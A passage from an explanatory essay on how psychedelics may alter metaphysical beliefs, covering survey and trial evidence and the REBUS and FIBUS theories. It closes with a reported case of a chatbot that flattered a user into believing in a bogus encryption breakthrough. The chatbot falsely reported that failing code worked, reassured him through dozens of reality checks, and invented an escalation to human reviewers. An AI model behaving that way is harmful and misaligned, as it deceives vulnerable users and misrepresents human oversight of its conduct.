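| Some non-human primates are conscious | 2.10 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Some four-legged animals are conscious | 1.91 | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| Some insects are conscious | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Some fungi are conscious | 0.67 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Plants are conscious | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
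| Rocks and similar natural objects are conscious | −1.19 | −1.04 | −0.90 |
| Chairs, buildings and similar objects are conscious | −1.63 | −1.45 | −1.43 |
| The universe is conscious | 1.40 | 1.58 | 1.60 |

Ratings of materialism, idealism and dualism barely changed among the 623 people who rated them at all three time points. Religious identity barely changed either. Believers went from 46.1% of the sample before the session to 46.6% two to three months later, and non-believers went from 24.4% to 25.4%.

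Mind perception did rise among the 255 people who completed those questions each time. The increase was largest for insects, at about half a point on the seven-point scale, followed by fungi and plants. By the last survey, every mind-perception increase in the table was statistically significant except the one for chairs and buildings, which had been significant only at the first follow-up. Participants' ratings of their own and other people's consciousness were so high at the start that they could hardly go up.

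A physicalist can consistently believe that an ant's nervous system produces some dim form of experience, and may be right, so becoming more willing to credit ants with experience does not mean rejecting physicalism. Attributing consciousness to a rock is much harder to reconcile with physicalism, and after psilocybin the average participant still disagreed that rocks are conscious, though less firmly. A few hours on psilocybin provide no obvious new evidence about insects. Unless the experience prompted people to read about insect brains, their extra confidence that insects are conscious was probably unjustified, though for most people the increase was small.

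The study's main weakness was dropout. At signup, 7,989 people answered the questions on metaphysics and religion, but only 1,182 answered them two to four weeks after the session and 657 (8% of the original group) at the end. Nayak and colleagues added the mind-perception questions after the study had begun. Of the 1,159 people who answered those before their session, 255 completed all three rounds. If people who had powerful experiences were more willing to keep filling in questionnaires, dropout would exaggerate any change. That might explain part of the rise in mind perception, but it makes the lack of change in materialism more convincing. Dropout could hide a real shift only if the people whose worldview changed most were the ones who left. Someone who has just lost faith in science may not want to help a university study, but this pattern seems less likely.

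The study had no comparison group, so the rise in mind perception could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly or from spending time among other psychedelic users. It seems less likely that participants had become readier to agree with unusual statements in general, because agreement with idealism and dualism did not rise among much the same people in the same surveys.

The study also allows a check on the 2022 survey. Nayak and colleagues point out that the 2022 participants, who rated their earlier beliefs from memory, gave lower consciousness ratings for before their trip than the 2024 participants, who gave theirs beforehand. The ratings for afterwards were similar in the two studies. The difference could arise because people underestimated how much they had already believed, or because people who started out sceptical were more likely to have a change to report and so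 to answer the advertisement.

For religious identity, selection looks like a bigger problem than faulty recall. Among 172 people in the 2024 study who had never taken a psychedelic, 33% were believers beforehand, close to the 29% that people recalled in the 2022 survey. Afterward, the share of believers was only 34% in the 2024 group, compared with 59% in the 2022 survey, which had asked for people whose beliefs had changed.

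### Why the two prospective studies disagree

Both Timmermann and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues questioned people before and after, so recall bias cannot explain why only one team found a shift away from physicalism. Chance is also a poor explanation. In the 2024 study, the margin of error for the change in determinism was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the materialism question had a similar spread of answers from the same number of people. The study would almost certainly have detected an average shift as large as the one in the ceremony study.

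Part of the gap comes from how each team calculated its effect sizes. Timmermann and colleagues divided the average change by how much individual changes varied, while Nayak and colleagues divided it by how much people's ratings varied. People who lean more towards physicalism than others before a ceremony mostly still do afterwards, so changes vary less than ratings do. Dividing by the variation in ratings would make the ceremony results somewhat smaller than 0.33 and 0.46, but they would still be well above the 2024 figures for materialism, idealism and dualism, which ranged from −0.06 to 0.03.

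The participants also differed. Everyone in the 2021 study planned a ceremony or another guided experience, while only 2–4% in the 2024 study took psilocybin in a ceremony. First-time users made up 43% of the 2021 before-and-after sample but 13–14% of the 2024 one. Experienced users may have changed their minds years earlier, on their first trip. The 2024 data provide some support for this, as first-time users became less materialist after two to three months (by 0.27 standard deviations) and moved further towards thinking the universe conscious. But the materialism result comes from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests, and in the same analysis first-time users shifted slightly towards atheism.

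Perhaps the most important difference is that the studies asked different questions. The score in the 2021 study included belief in other realms, magical transitions between them, and a principle that science could never explain. The 2024 study asked about none of these, and it also left panpsychism out of its metaphysical questions. Its participants on average rejected materialism, idealism and dualism, which suggests that none of the three described what they believed. In the 2022 survey, agreement with the panpsychist statement that mind is fundamentally part of all matter had risen from 35% to 71%, one of the larger changes.

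The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. After taking psychedelics, people in both studies were a little more inclined to see mind in the world around them. In the 2021 study, they agreed more that mind is "a fundamental quality of all things in the universe", which Timmermann and colleagues counted as a metaphysical belief, and in the 2024 study, they agreed more that the universe is conscious, which Nayak and colleagues counted as mind perception. The evidence is weaker on whether people also became more inclined to believe in a separate spiritual realm, because only the ceremony study and the small depression trial measured this belief prospectively.

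### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A placebo-controlled trial illustrates why the timing of the questions matters. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 89 healthy volunteers who received 10 mg or 25 mg of psilocybin, or a placebo. Eight days and 85 days later, the volunteers rated how much they had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). Spirituality ratings at day 85 averaged 0.53 and 0.50 in the two psilocybin groups and 0.13 in the placebo group. Religiousness ratings stayed at about zero in all three groups.

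The trial's evidence that psilocybin makes people more spiritual, for nearly three months at least, comes only from asking participants afterwards how much they had changed, and Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues think it very likely that most knew whether they had taken the drug. Both psilocybin groups also said they had become more concerned for other people, but questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility, given before and after, showed no difference between the groups. The two kinds of questionnaire overlap only partly, so both results could be accurate. Still, people seem to report more change when asked how much a psychedelic has changed them than when they answer the same questions before and after taking it.

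In *Changes in neuroticism and values after naturalistic use of psychedelics and MDMA*, Calder, Diehl and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values twice after they had taken the drugs. They recruited people for a study of "how psychedelics affect people", without saying that it would cover values. A week after the experience, 74 participants rated spirituality as about one point more important in their lives on a ten-point scale, but after four weeks the increase was no longer significant. Only 58 people completed the study and all of them had used such drugs before, so it could easily have missed a small lasting change. It also measured how important spirituality was to people, not what they believed exists.

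Population surveys, by contrast, link psychedelic use to less religious belief. *How Does Psychedelic Use Relate to Aspects of Religiosity/Spirituality*, by Cherniak and Granqvist, used two British studies that have each followed more than 11,000 people, one group born in 1958 and the other in 1970. Dolan (2025), in *Psychedelics linked to religious disaffiliation—but not spiritual change—in large-scale study*, reports that people who had taken LSD or psilocybin were more likely to have left a religion and less likely to believe in God or an afterlife. The same was true of people who had used cannabis or amphetamines, so the pattern probably reflects the sort of person who takes illegal drugs more than anything specific to psychedelics.

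Cherniak and Granqvist also surveyed 9,732 adults in Britain and the United States twice, two months apart, and found that psychedelic use in between did not predict any change in how religious or spiritual people considered themselves. *Longitudinal associations between psychedelic use and meditation practices* probably describes the same survey, since the number of people, the countries and the period all match, and it reports that only 100 respondents had taken a psychedelic between the two rounds. If so, the result rests on about a hundred users and two broad questions, too little to rule out a modest shift.

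On average, psychedelics do not seem to increase beliefs odder than panpsychism. Carhart-Harris, de Wied and Kettner, in *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms*, followed people through a planned psychedelic experience, starting with 654 participants and ending with 212. Magical thinking did not change, and delusion-like ideas had become less common a month later. People who became unwell may have been less likely to reply, so the study is weak evidence about rare bad reactions, but it is evidence against the idea that psychedelics make the typical user more credulous about everything.

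### Do the new beliefs make people feel better?

In the ceremony study, people who moved further from physicalism reported larger gains in well-being at both four weeks and six months. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that non-physicalist beliefs may protect people in distress, as religious faith sometimes does. Believing that consciousness survives death might comfort a frightened person.

The correlation has several other possible explanations. People who feel better may become more receptive to hopeful ideas about the universe. A beautiful experience in good company might improve someone's mood and change their beliefs, without either affecting the other. Some people may be keen to describe the ceremony as a success, and so answer every questionnaire more positively. Timmermann and colleagues also suggest that the benefit may come from loosening rigid beliefs of any kind, not from giving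 up physicalism in particular.

The support offered for the link comes from the depression trial, where patients who responded to psilocybin shifted further from physicalism than patients who responded to escitalopram. This comparison cannot show that changing one's beliefs helps with depression. If psilocybin shifted everyone's beliefs equally, whether or not they responded to treatment, the psilocybin responders would still show the larger shift. A more useful comparison would be between patients who responded to psilocybin and patients who took it and did not respond. The difference was also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.17 to 1.26.

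Later work has not made the link much clearer. Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024), in *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, surveyed 701 people who had taken psychedelics. Those who had used them more tended to believe more strongly in idealism, and stronger belief in idealism went with greater well-being. Non-physicalist belief in general did not statistically account for the link between use and well-being. The survey measured everything at one time, so it could not show which came first. *Embracing change*, a 2025 study of long-term ayahuasca users, found that acceptance of impermanence helped account for their different attitude to death. Its results were evidence against the theory that non-physicalist beliefs reduce the fear of dying.

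Even if the beliefs do help, that would not be evidence that they are true or well founded, but it would give people a reason to hold on to them.

### How strong is the case for lasting change?

Psychedelics quite likely make people slightly more inclined to attribute consciousness to other things, for at least two to three months. A prospective study and retrospective research both found an increase, and the prospective study did not recruit people by asking about belief. A controlled trial that measured mind perception before and after taking the drug could still overturn this conclusion.

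The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that psychedelics cause lasting shifts away from physicalism. The longest before-and-after evidence covers six months and 122 people, most or all of whom chose a ceremonial or guided setting. The eight-year figure depends on memory. Only the depression trial tested whether the drug itself was responsible, and its result was borderline even before allowing for failed blinding. A shift among first-time users in spiritual settings seems plausible, but there is little reason to expect one in the average person who takes mushrooms at home.

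Averages can also hide rare conversions. If one user in a hundred swung from clear agreement with materialism (+2) to clear disagreement (−2), the group's average would fall by only 0.04 points. In a sample of 623 people, that would be about six converts, and their effect on the average would have been indistinguishable from noise in the 2024 study.

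## How could a drug make an idea feel true?

Some people come out of a psilocybin session more certain about insects and the universe, even though the drug gives them no new arguments about either. The most influential explanations start from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and adjusts its guesses when the signals don't fit.

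### Weighing assumptions against signals

According to this theory, the brain works as a hierarchy. Lower levels process details such as edges and movement, while higher levels hold general assumptions such as "walls stay still" or "I am a shy person". Higher levels send predictions down, and lower levels send back the mismatch, or prediction error. Expected sights should therefore cause less activity at the lower levels than surprising ones. PsyPost's *Psychedelics open a new window on the mechanisms of perception* (2021) reports that scans of the visual cortex show this pattern.

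When an assumption and a signal disagree, the brain has to settle how far to trust each one. The theory holds that it goes by precision, meaning how reliable it takes each of them to be. Mathematically, precision is one divided by the variance, so a guess that is unlikely to be far off has high precision. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (assumption's precision × expected value + signal's precision × signalled value) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

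Suppose someone is looking at a wall, and noise in their visual system suggests it has just moved by 10 mm. They assume walls move by 0 mm, with a precision of 99, and the signal has a precision of 1. The estimate, weighted by precision, is 0.1 mm, which is too small to notice. If the precision of the assumption drops to 4, the estimate rises to 2 mm and the wall appears to breathe. These numbers are invented, but *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) uses breathing walls as an example of the effects of a moderate psychedelic dose.

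### REBUS, or relaxed beliefs under psychedelics

Carhart-Harris and Friston propose that psychedelics weaken the brain's assumptions, especially its highest-level ones. The drug first activates serotonin 2A receptors. Many of these sit on deep pyramidal cells, large neurons in the cortex that are thought to carry the brain's predictions. The cells become easier to excite and fire out of step with one another, which weakens the slow rhythms they normally produce together. Carhart-Harris and Friston interpret this as a loss of precision, meaning that the brain holds its assumptions with less confidence. Prediction errors that a confident assumption would have suppressed can then travel up the hierarchy and change the assumptions at the top.

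Carhart-Harris and Friston expect the drug to affect abstract beliefs most, partly because the senses do less to constrain them. A person can check a wall by looking at it again, but has nothing comparable to look at when they doubt what kind of person they are. As the drug wears off, beliefs become firm again, though not necessarily in their old form. They compare this process to annealing, in which a metalworker heats a metal so that its structure can shift and then lets it cool.

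This explanation has a gap. When two bell-curve uncertainties combine, the precision of the result is the sum of the two precisions. For the wall, the total was 100 before the drug and 5 after it, so the person sees more movement but is less sure how much there was. Weakened assumptions can explain why someone becomes open to a new idea, but on their own they should produce doubt rather than a feeling of revelation.

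To explain insight, Carhart-Harris and Friston add a process called Bayesian model reduction, in which the brain simplifies an explanation without taking in new facts. Suppose a woman believes that each of her five friends has a different reason for not calling her, and then realises that she stopped calling them first. One cause has replaced five, which would probably feel like an insight. But the belief that they are all plotting against her would also replace five causes with one. Model reduction balances fit against simplicity, and a simple explanation can still be false.

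Carhart-Harris and Friston also suggest that people may adopt a strange belief because uncertainty is unpleasant. People seem to need an explanation for a very intense experience, and a fantastical one may feel better than none. They think delusions can form this way in early psychosis. They expect this to be less common with psychedelics, because most users start out mentally stable, anticipate odd experiences, and return to normal within hours.

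### What researchers have measured

The first step of REBUS has good support. Psychedelics that bind more tightly to the serotonin 2A receptor tend to be more potent. Brain recordings also reliably show that psychedelics weaken the alpha rhythm, which cycles about ten times a second. In one hub of the brain, larger drops in alpha were associated with higher ratings of ego dissolution (losing the sense of a separate self) under both psilocybin and LSD. *Pivotal mental states* (2020) also reports that when DMT took effect, waves of brain activity quickly switched from travelling mostly down the hierarchy to mostly up it.

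Some evidence also comes from studies of perception. On LSD, people's brains reacted less when a different tone interrupted a series of identical ones, as if they had formed a weaker expectation of what would come next. On psilocybin, people were less likely to fill in an illusory triangle suggested by shapes at its corners.

None of these experiments measured how firmly anyone held a belief about themselves or the universe, and Carhart-Harris and Friston acknowledge that the perceptual tests do not directly concern high-level assumptions. The claims that deep pyramidal cells carry beliefs and that a weaker alpha rhythm means less confidence in them are both inferences. The model may be right, but there is better evidence for its account of how people perceive tones and triangles than for its account of the beliefs people most want it to explain.

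The philosopher Fink (2022), in *Psychedelics Favour Understanding Rather Than Knowledge*, also asks why the drugs would weaken assumptions more than signals, since the receptors are common in lower sensory areas too. If the drug cut both precisions in the wall example to a tenth of their values, 9.9 and 0.1, the estimate would still be 0.1 mm and the wall would still not appear to move. Carhart-Harris and Friston accept that the primary visual cortex has many of these receptors, but argue that their high density at the top of the hierarchy matters more. Their argument is plausible, but the brain recordings do not measure either precision directly.

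### FIBUS, or false insights and beliefs under psychedelics

REBUS is mainly a theory of how the drugs act on the brain. In *An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics*, McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues (2024) set out to explain how that action could leave people with false beliefs. Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* summarizes their theory and includes three reviewers' objections and the replies.

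The theory is that a psychedelic makes it harder to make sense of incoming information, which leads to more moments of insight and more noetic feelings. Some of these insights will be valuable. But the assumptions the drug has weakened include a lot of useful knowledge that would normally rule out bad ideas before anyone took them seriously. More wrong ideas should get through, and some will feel like insights. After the session, people may forget much of what happened but remain confident in what they realised. A man might remember suddenly feeling certain that his brother had always resented him, but not what made him think so, which would make the idea hard to check.

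McGovern and colleagues use dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward and motivation, to explain the confidence. They propose that the brain estimates how much to trust each idea that comes to mind, and that dopamine helps set this level of trust. If dopamine rises during a trip for reasons unrelated to an idea's quality, a poor idea could feel certain. This would help fill the gap in REBUS by explaining why people might come away with conviction and not only doubt.

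They also say that context, meaning the person's expectations and surroundings, plays a role. A misleading context can supply the content of a false insight, while a good therapist might encourage the person to treat new ideas as tentative until they have thought about them sober.

Researchers have measured only part of this. *Meditating on psychedelics* (2024) reports that insight scores rose more in people at a mindfulness retreat who took DMT with harmine (a plant compound also found in ayahuasca) than in those who took a placebo. Carhart-Harris and Friston describe a double-blind study in which psilocybin produced more reported psychological insight than dextromethorphan, a cough medicine that alters consciousness at high doses. These results suggest that the drugs make people feel more insightful, but they don't show whether the insights are less accurate than usual. McGovern and colleagues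 proposed a future experiment to test accuracy by giving people problems to solve on different doses, so the central claim of FIBUS was still a prediction.

The evidence on dopamine is weaker. *Pharmacological Enhancement of Dopamine Neurotransmission Does Not Affect Illusory Pattern Perception* (2024) reports an experiment in which healthy people given a drug that raised dopamine activity were no more likely to see patterns in noise. This counts against a simple link between dopamine and false discoveries, but it does not refute FIBUS, because seeing a pattern is different from feeling sure of an idea. McGovern and colleagues suggest measuring dopamine during a trip with brain scans or blood samples. The scans would be more informative, since dopamine barely crosses between the blood and the brain.

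One reviewer asked how the theory explains unpleasant insights. McGovern and colleagues answered that negative feelings can release dopamine too. That may be true, but it makes the dopamine claim harder to test, because under the theory both pleasant and unpleasant experiences can now produce conviction through dopamine.

Another reviewer, an expert on predictive processing, questioned the claim that a feeling of insight reflects a prediction error. The reviewer argued that a successful new explanation should reduce error, so the feeling seems more likely to reflect the confident belief that results. McGovern and colleagues replied that an idea can reduce error unconsciously and still surprise people when they become aware of it. They conceded that ideas may not fit perfectly into this mathematical framework.

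In a signed review, Hartmut Blank recommended rejecting the paper. He thought it added little to REBUS and doubted that anyone could falsify such a general theory. The authors responded by adding testable predictions, which partly answers him. If people on psilocybin had no more false insights than sober people solving the same problems, that would be strong evidence against FIBUS.

### Could psychedelics strengthen beliefs instead?

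*On the varieties of conscious experiences* (Safron, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that psychedelics strengthen some beliefs. People on these drugs see faces in random patterns and find deep meaning in coincidences, as if their expectations were overriding their senses. If the drugs only weakened assumptions, people should see the world more as it is. This view also explains the noetic quality more directly than REBUS does, since a stronger belief feels more certain.

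Safron and colleagues suggest that low to moderate doses make groups of deep pyramidal cells fire together more strongly, which would amplify predictions, and that the cells stop firing in sync, as REBUS describes, only at high doses. They call the combined theory ALBUS, for "altered beliefs under psychedelics".

Visual illusions could help to separate these views, because many illusions depend on the brain's assumptions. In the hollow-mask illusion, for example, the inside of a mask seems to bulge outwards because people expect faces to be convex. The theories predict different results:

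| | Low to moderate dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs only weaken assumptions | Illusions become weaker | Illusions become weaker |
| Drugs only strengthen assumptions | Illusions become stronger | Illusions become stronger |
| Safron and colleagues' combined theory | Illusions become stronger | Illusions become weaker |

There is some evidence that people on psychedelics are more likely to see the hollow mask as hollow, which supports the idea that the drugs weaken assumptions. Fink suggests another explanation, that people already know the mask is hollow and the drug helps them see it that way. Either way, the result doesn't settle what happens at low doses, and Safron and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack good data across the full range of doses.

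Even an increase in illusions would be hard to interpret, because a psychedelic that weakened the highest-level assumptions might stop them from restraining lower-level expectations, which could then become stronger. Safron and colleagues therefore think the most useful result would be a stronger illusion of a simple visual feature at a low dose, since high-level assumptions are less likely to be involved in that case. Some hallucinations may not involve beliefs at all. *Defining ‘psychedelic’* attributes the geometric patterns people see to direct excitation of the visual cortex.

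Existing surveys can't show whether beliefs weaken or strengthen during a trip. Timmermann and colleagues found signs that some people's belief in panpsychism and dualism had hardened after a ceremony, but they asked weeks later. Those beliefs could have weakened during the trip, changed, and hardened again afterwards, or they could have strengthened from the start. Asking people during the session, at several doses, how sure they are of their existing convictions would be a more direct test than using an illusion.

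### Suggestibility

If a psychedelic makes ideas in general feel truer, the ideas people encounter while on it matter a great deal. Carhart-Harris and Friston describe people on psychedelics as highly suggestible, like children. The main experiment behind this claim had only ten participants, all healthy volunteers. In 2015, a team led by Carhart-Harris gave them LSD on one occasion and a placebo on another, and they responded more strongly to suggestions on LSD. The suggestions were for imagined experiences, such as an arm growing heavy, so the study did not show that people on LSD would more readily accept a claim about the universe.

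People have long remarked that in the psychedelic therapy of the 1950s and 1960s, patients had Freudian visions if their therapist was Freudian and Jungian ones if their therapist was Jungian. Carhart-Harris and Friston think this goes too far, because two theories could describe the same unconscious material in different words. This is possible, but suggestion is a simpler explanation, particularly where the theories disagree. It would also explain why people at a spiritual retreat might form different beliefs from people who take mushrooms at home.

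### Is a belief false because a drug produced it?

Where a belief came from does not determine whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Fink uses this case to distinguish discovering an idea from justifying it. The dream may have given Kekulé the idea, but chemists accept the ring structure because of the evidence.

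A drug can likewise lead someone to a true belief. *How do psychedelics impact people with a history of non-affective psychosis?* (2025) describes six people who realised during psychedelic experiences that their hallucinations or delusions were not real. One of them, John, took DMT during a psychotic episode and became convinced, correctly, that he needed a doctor because he could not trust his own mind. He sought care and recovered after a doctor prescribed an antipsychotic. The study interviewed only a small number of people and did not measure how often psychedelics make psychosis worse.

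The origin of a belief still affects how much confidence it deserves. Fink considers whether psychedelic insights could be justified because a reliable process produces them, as with beliefs based on eyesight. He doubts it because a few sessions cannot establish a track record, and because suggestibility and known false insights count against reliability. He concludes that the drugs can help people find true ideas but cannot justify them, except in special cases such as learning what a psychedelic experience feels like.

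If a psychedelic makes wrong ideas feel insightful as readily as right ones, the feeling doesn't seem to be evidence that any of them are true, though an idea might still be worth investigating.

### The comforting delusion objection

Some critics argue that psychedelic therapy is wrong even if it makes patients feel better. Caporuscio (2022), in *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, sets out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

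1. Psychedelic therapy works by giving people comforting beliefs, for example that a divine consciousness underlies everything.
2. These beliefs are incompatible with naturalism, the view that only the natural world exists, and so are probably false.
3. Acquiring false beliefs is a cost, and in this case it outweighs the psychological benefits.

Conclusion: Doctors should not recommend psychedelic therapy.

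The philosopher Chris Letheby, in *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), thinks patients improve because they form new beliefs about themselves, such as "My identity is not tied to being a smoker". He denies that the therapy works by producing comforting delusions, which he accepts would be a serious problem. Letheby argues that rigid assumptions about oneself can keep a person from noticing contrary evidence. If a psychedelic weakens those assumptions, as REBUS proposes, it can make the person more likely to see certain facts about themselves accurately. He grants that some of these insights will be false and that patients need to examine them when sober.

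Caporuscio points out that the same reasoning applies to the outside world, where weakened assumptions help people see a hollow mask correctly. It therefore doesn't justify trusting insights about oneself more than other insights. A habitual liar could leave therapy convinced that he is honest and dependable, and that belief would be as much a comforting delusion as a belief in cosmic love.

Caporuscio offers a different reason to treat beliefs about oneself as special, which is that acting on them can make them true. She imagines Maria, who has long thought of herself as independent and kept other people at a distance. During a trip, Maria becomes convinced that she has a deep desire for human connection. This may be false at the time, but if she acts on it by calling her family and letting her friends get closer, months later she may really want their company. Acting on the belief that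 all moments in time are equally real could not make it true.

This is a good argument, but it only covers beliefs that people can act on. Maria could also become convinced that she has forgiven her father, when she has only stopped thinking about him. Caporuscio acknowledges that the mechanism can do harm. If someone has a bad trip and decides they are incapable of happiness, they may withdraw from everything that could have made them happy.

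It is unclear whether changes in belief are what help patients. Blaise (2026), in *These aren't the beliefs you're looking for*, argues that loosening beliefs could just as easily make people worse, so a theory of why therapy works must also explain why the changes are usually good. She proposes that the experience has to feel positive. She cites a small study in which smokers who quit after taking psilocybin had reported stronger mystical experiences than those who did not quit, although the drug had felt about equally intense to both groups. Since the mystical experience questionnaire partly measures joy, this result fits Blaise's explanation as well as it fits the claim that patients benefit from believing in a divine consciousness. So neither the objection's first premise nor Letheby's alternative has been proven.

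The second premise is also open to dispute. Jylkkä (2024), in *Naturalism and the hard problem of mysticism in psychedelic science*, argues that a claim can be outside the reach of science without contradicting it. Science describes how things behave and what instruments detect, but may not describe what things are in themselves. A mystic who says that everything is ultimately one could be talking about this deeper nature. The mystic still has to explain how an event in one person's brain could reveal the nature of everything outside it, which Jylkkä calls the hard problem. He thinks psychedelics may make people more aware of what their own consciousness is, but finds no clear way for that awareness to tell them about the rest of reality. He concludes that mystical claims may be compatible with naturalism but are "not verifiable".

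If Jylkkä is right, critics cannot simply call these beliefs false, but they could instead object that the therapy produces comforting but unearned convictions. This objection is harder to answer because it does not depend on naturalism. It is also less damning, because a belief that might be true seems a smaller drawback than one that is almost certainly false.

How much a false belief matters depends on what the person does with it. A dying patient who becomes certain that consciousness survives death may lose little if she is wrong, but a patient who becomes certain that the universe will heal her tumour might refuse surgery. A single verdict on psychedelic therapy is therefore unlikely to be right for both.

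### Beliefs that can be checked and beliefs that cannot

Some beliefs that people come away from a trip with are about ordinary facts. One patient in a psilocybin trial for depression seemed to recover a repressed memory, and Carhart-Harris and Friston write that such reports are not uncommon. They suggest accepting these experiences as "psychologically real", meaning that the experiences help the person make sense of their life, whether or not they are accurate.

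This approach is reasonable for a vision of cosmic love but risky for a memory. If a woman recalls during a session that her uncle abused her, it matters a great deal to both of them whether he did. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* (2025) notes that early LSD researchers found memories mixed with fantasies and symbols, and that some people reported remembering their own birth or past lives. More recent work suggests that psychedelics can distort the sense of familiarity, so that something new later seems remembered. A vivid recovered memory could therefore be true, false or a mixture, and the woman cannot tell which from how real it feels.

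She may be able to find out in other ways. Letters, medical records or a sibling's account might support the memory or show that her uncle was living abroad at the time. Such checks are often inconclusive, especially decades later, but they can sometimes correct a mistake.

Nobody can check in this way whether all is mind, because no letter, medical record, brain scan or other evidence could show that the claim is false. At most, examining the belief when sober may reveal a contradiction or an unclear concept.

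## What happens when a chatbot user becomes convinced of a great discovery?

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, became convinced that he had found a mathematical formula that could break the encryption that protects bank payments. An expert can check a claim like this, unlike the claim that all is mind. Brooks had developed the formula over three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. He had no history of mental illness and had not finished high school.

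The case is unusually well documented because Brooks gave The New York Times his whole chat history. Hill and Freedman published the newspaper's investigation in August 2025, and DT Next ran a syndicated copy titled *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. They count 300 hours of conversation over 21 days, about 14 hours a day. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced more than a million.

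### From pi to "chronoarithmics"

It began when Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a song about the first 300 digits of pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. He had used chatbots for a couple of years, for recipes, for advice during his divorce, and once to ask whether a helping of shepherd's pie would kill his dog. The answers had always seemed right, and he had come to trust them.

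The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reviewed the transcript for the newspaper. She saw this as the point where the replies went from mostly straightforward and accurate to flattering.

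Brooks then suggested a vague idea about mathematics and time, which ChatGPT called "revolutionary". By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, he was asking whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people who had changed the world without formal degrees, including Leonardo da Vinci. Futurism reports that Brooks and ChatGPT settled on the name "chronoarithmics" because "temporal math" was too close to an existing field. In this theory, numbers can "emerge" over time rather than remaining static. ChatGPT suggested uses for the theory in logistics, cryptography, astronomy and quantum physics.

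Brooks seems to have become certain gradually, as one encouraging reply followed another, and this account describes no single overwhelming moment of revelation. He had doubts on the first night, and a few days later he was still joking, texting his best friend a screenshot and demanding his million dollars. On the fifth day he named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends had always said he would have once he got rich.

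### Asking for proof

Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT began writing programs to crack standard encryption. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported that they had worked. Brooks did not know enough to tell a real result from an invented one. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the formulas and programs for the newspaper and was not persuaded. He found that they mixed the precise technical meanings of words with looser ones. He also thought that long, polished replies with numbered lists made the work look more rigorous than it was.

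Brooks tried to check his idea, but this didn't protect him from a false insight because ChatGPT had supplied the test and its result, as well as much of the theory.

If an amateur like Brooks could crack encryption, the world's payments and secure communications were in danger, and ChatGPT told him to warn people. He wrote to computer security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. ChatGPT drafted the messages and recommended that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn.

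Only one person answered, a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, which would make their silence evidence for the theory. When he wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, it replied that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable".

Meanwhile the claims became more extravagant. ChatGPT proposed a levitation machine, a way of talking to animals, and a force-field vest that Brooks thought he could build for $400. It wrote business plans that included jobs for his closest friends. Some of those friends became convinced too, so he had fewer people around him who were likely to object. He was skipping meals, staying up late, and smoking more cannabis than usual.

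### More than fifty reality checks

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. The replies agreed with the story the two had built up, in which he was a genius, and argued against the doubts he had just typed. Nearly all of the reassurances followed a long record of praise, so they were not independent of one another.

Brooks was unsettled that no expert wrote back to say whether the findings were groundbreaking. He asked ChatGPT again whether it could all be a hallucination, and it answered, "The work is sound." He then described the project to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work, which put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks went back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument. He later called the moment of realisation "totally devastating".

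Brooks was persuaded by another chatbot, Gemini, and not by a mathematician. Gemini was right, but perhaps only because the story was new to it. Hill and Freedman tested this by giving excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asking each for the next reply. Wherever they joined the conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both models confirmed his breakthroughs while encouraging him to eat. The test was informal and used fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it suggests that switching to another company's chatbot would not have helped if Brooks had pasted in the conversation so far.

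After the break, Brooks tried to report what had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the full transcript, and Nolan (2025) describes his findings in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*. ChatGPT told Brooks that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI, where humans would review it as a high-severity incident. None of this was true, and ChatGPT had no way to escalate anything. According to Futurism, when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT gave more detail about the alert it had supposedly triggered. Despite his four years at OpenAI, Adler found these claims so convincing that he asked the company whether the feature now existed, so Brooks was unlikely to recognise from the text that they were false.

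Adler also found that OpenAI already had software that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but had not connected it to anything that would act on the results. When Brooks wrote to customer support, most replies were generic, including advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

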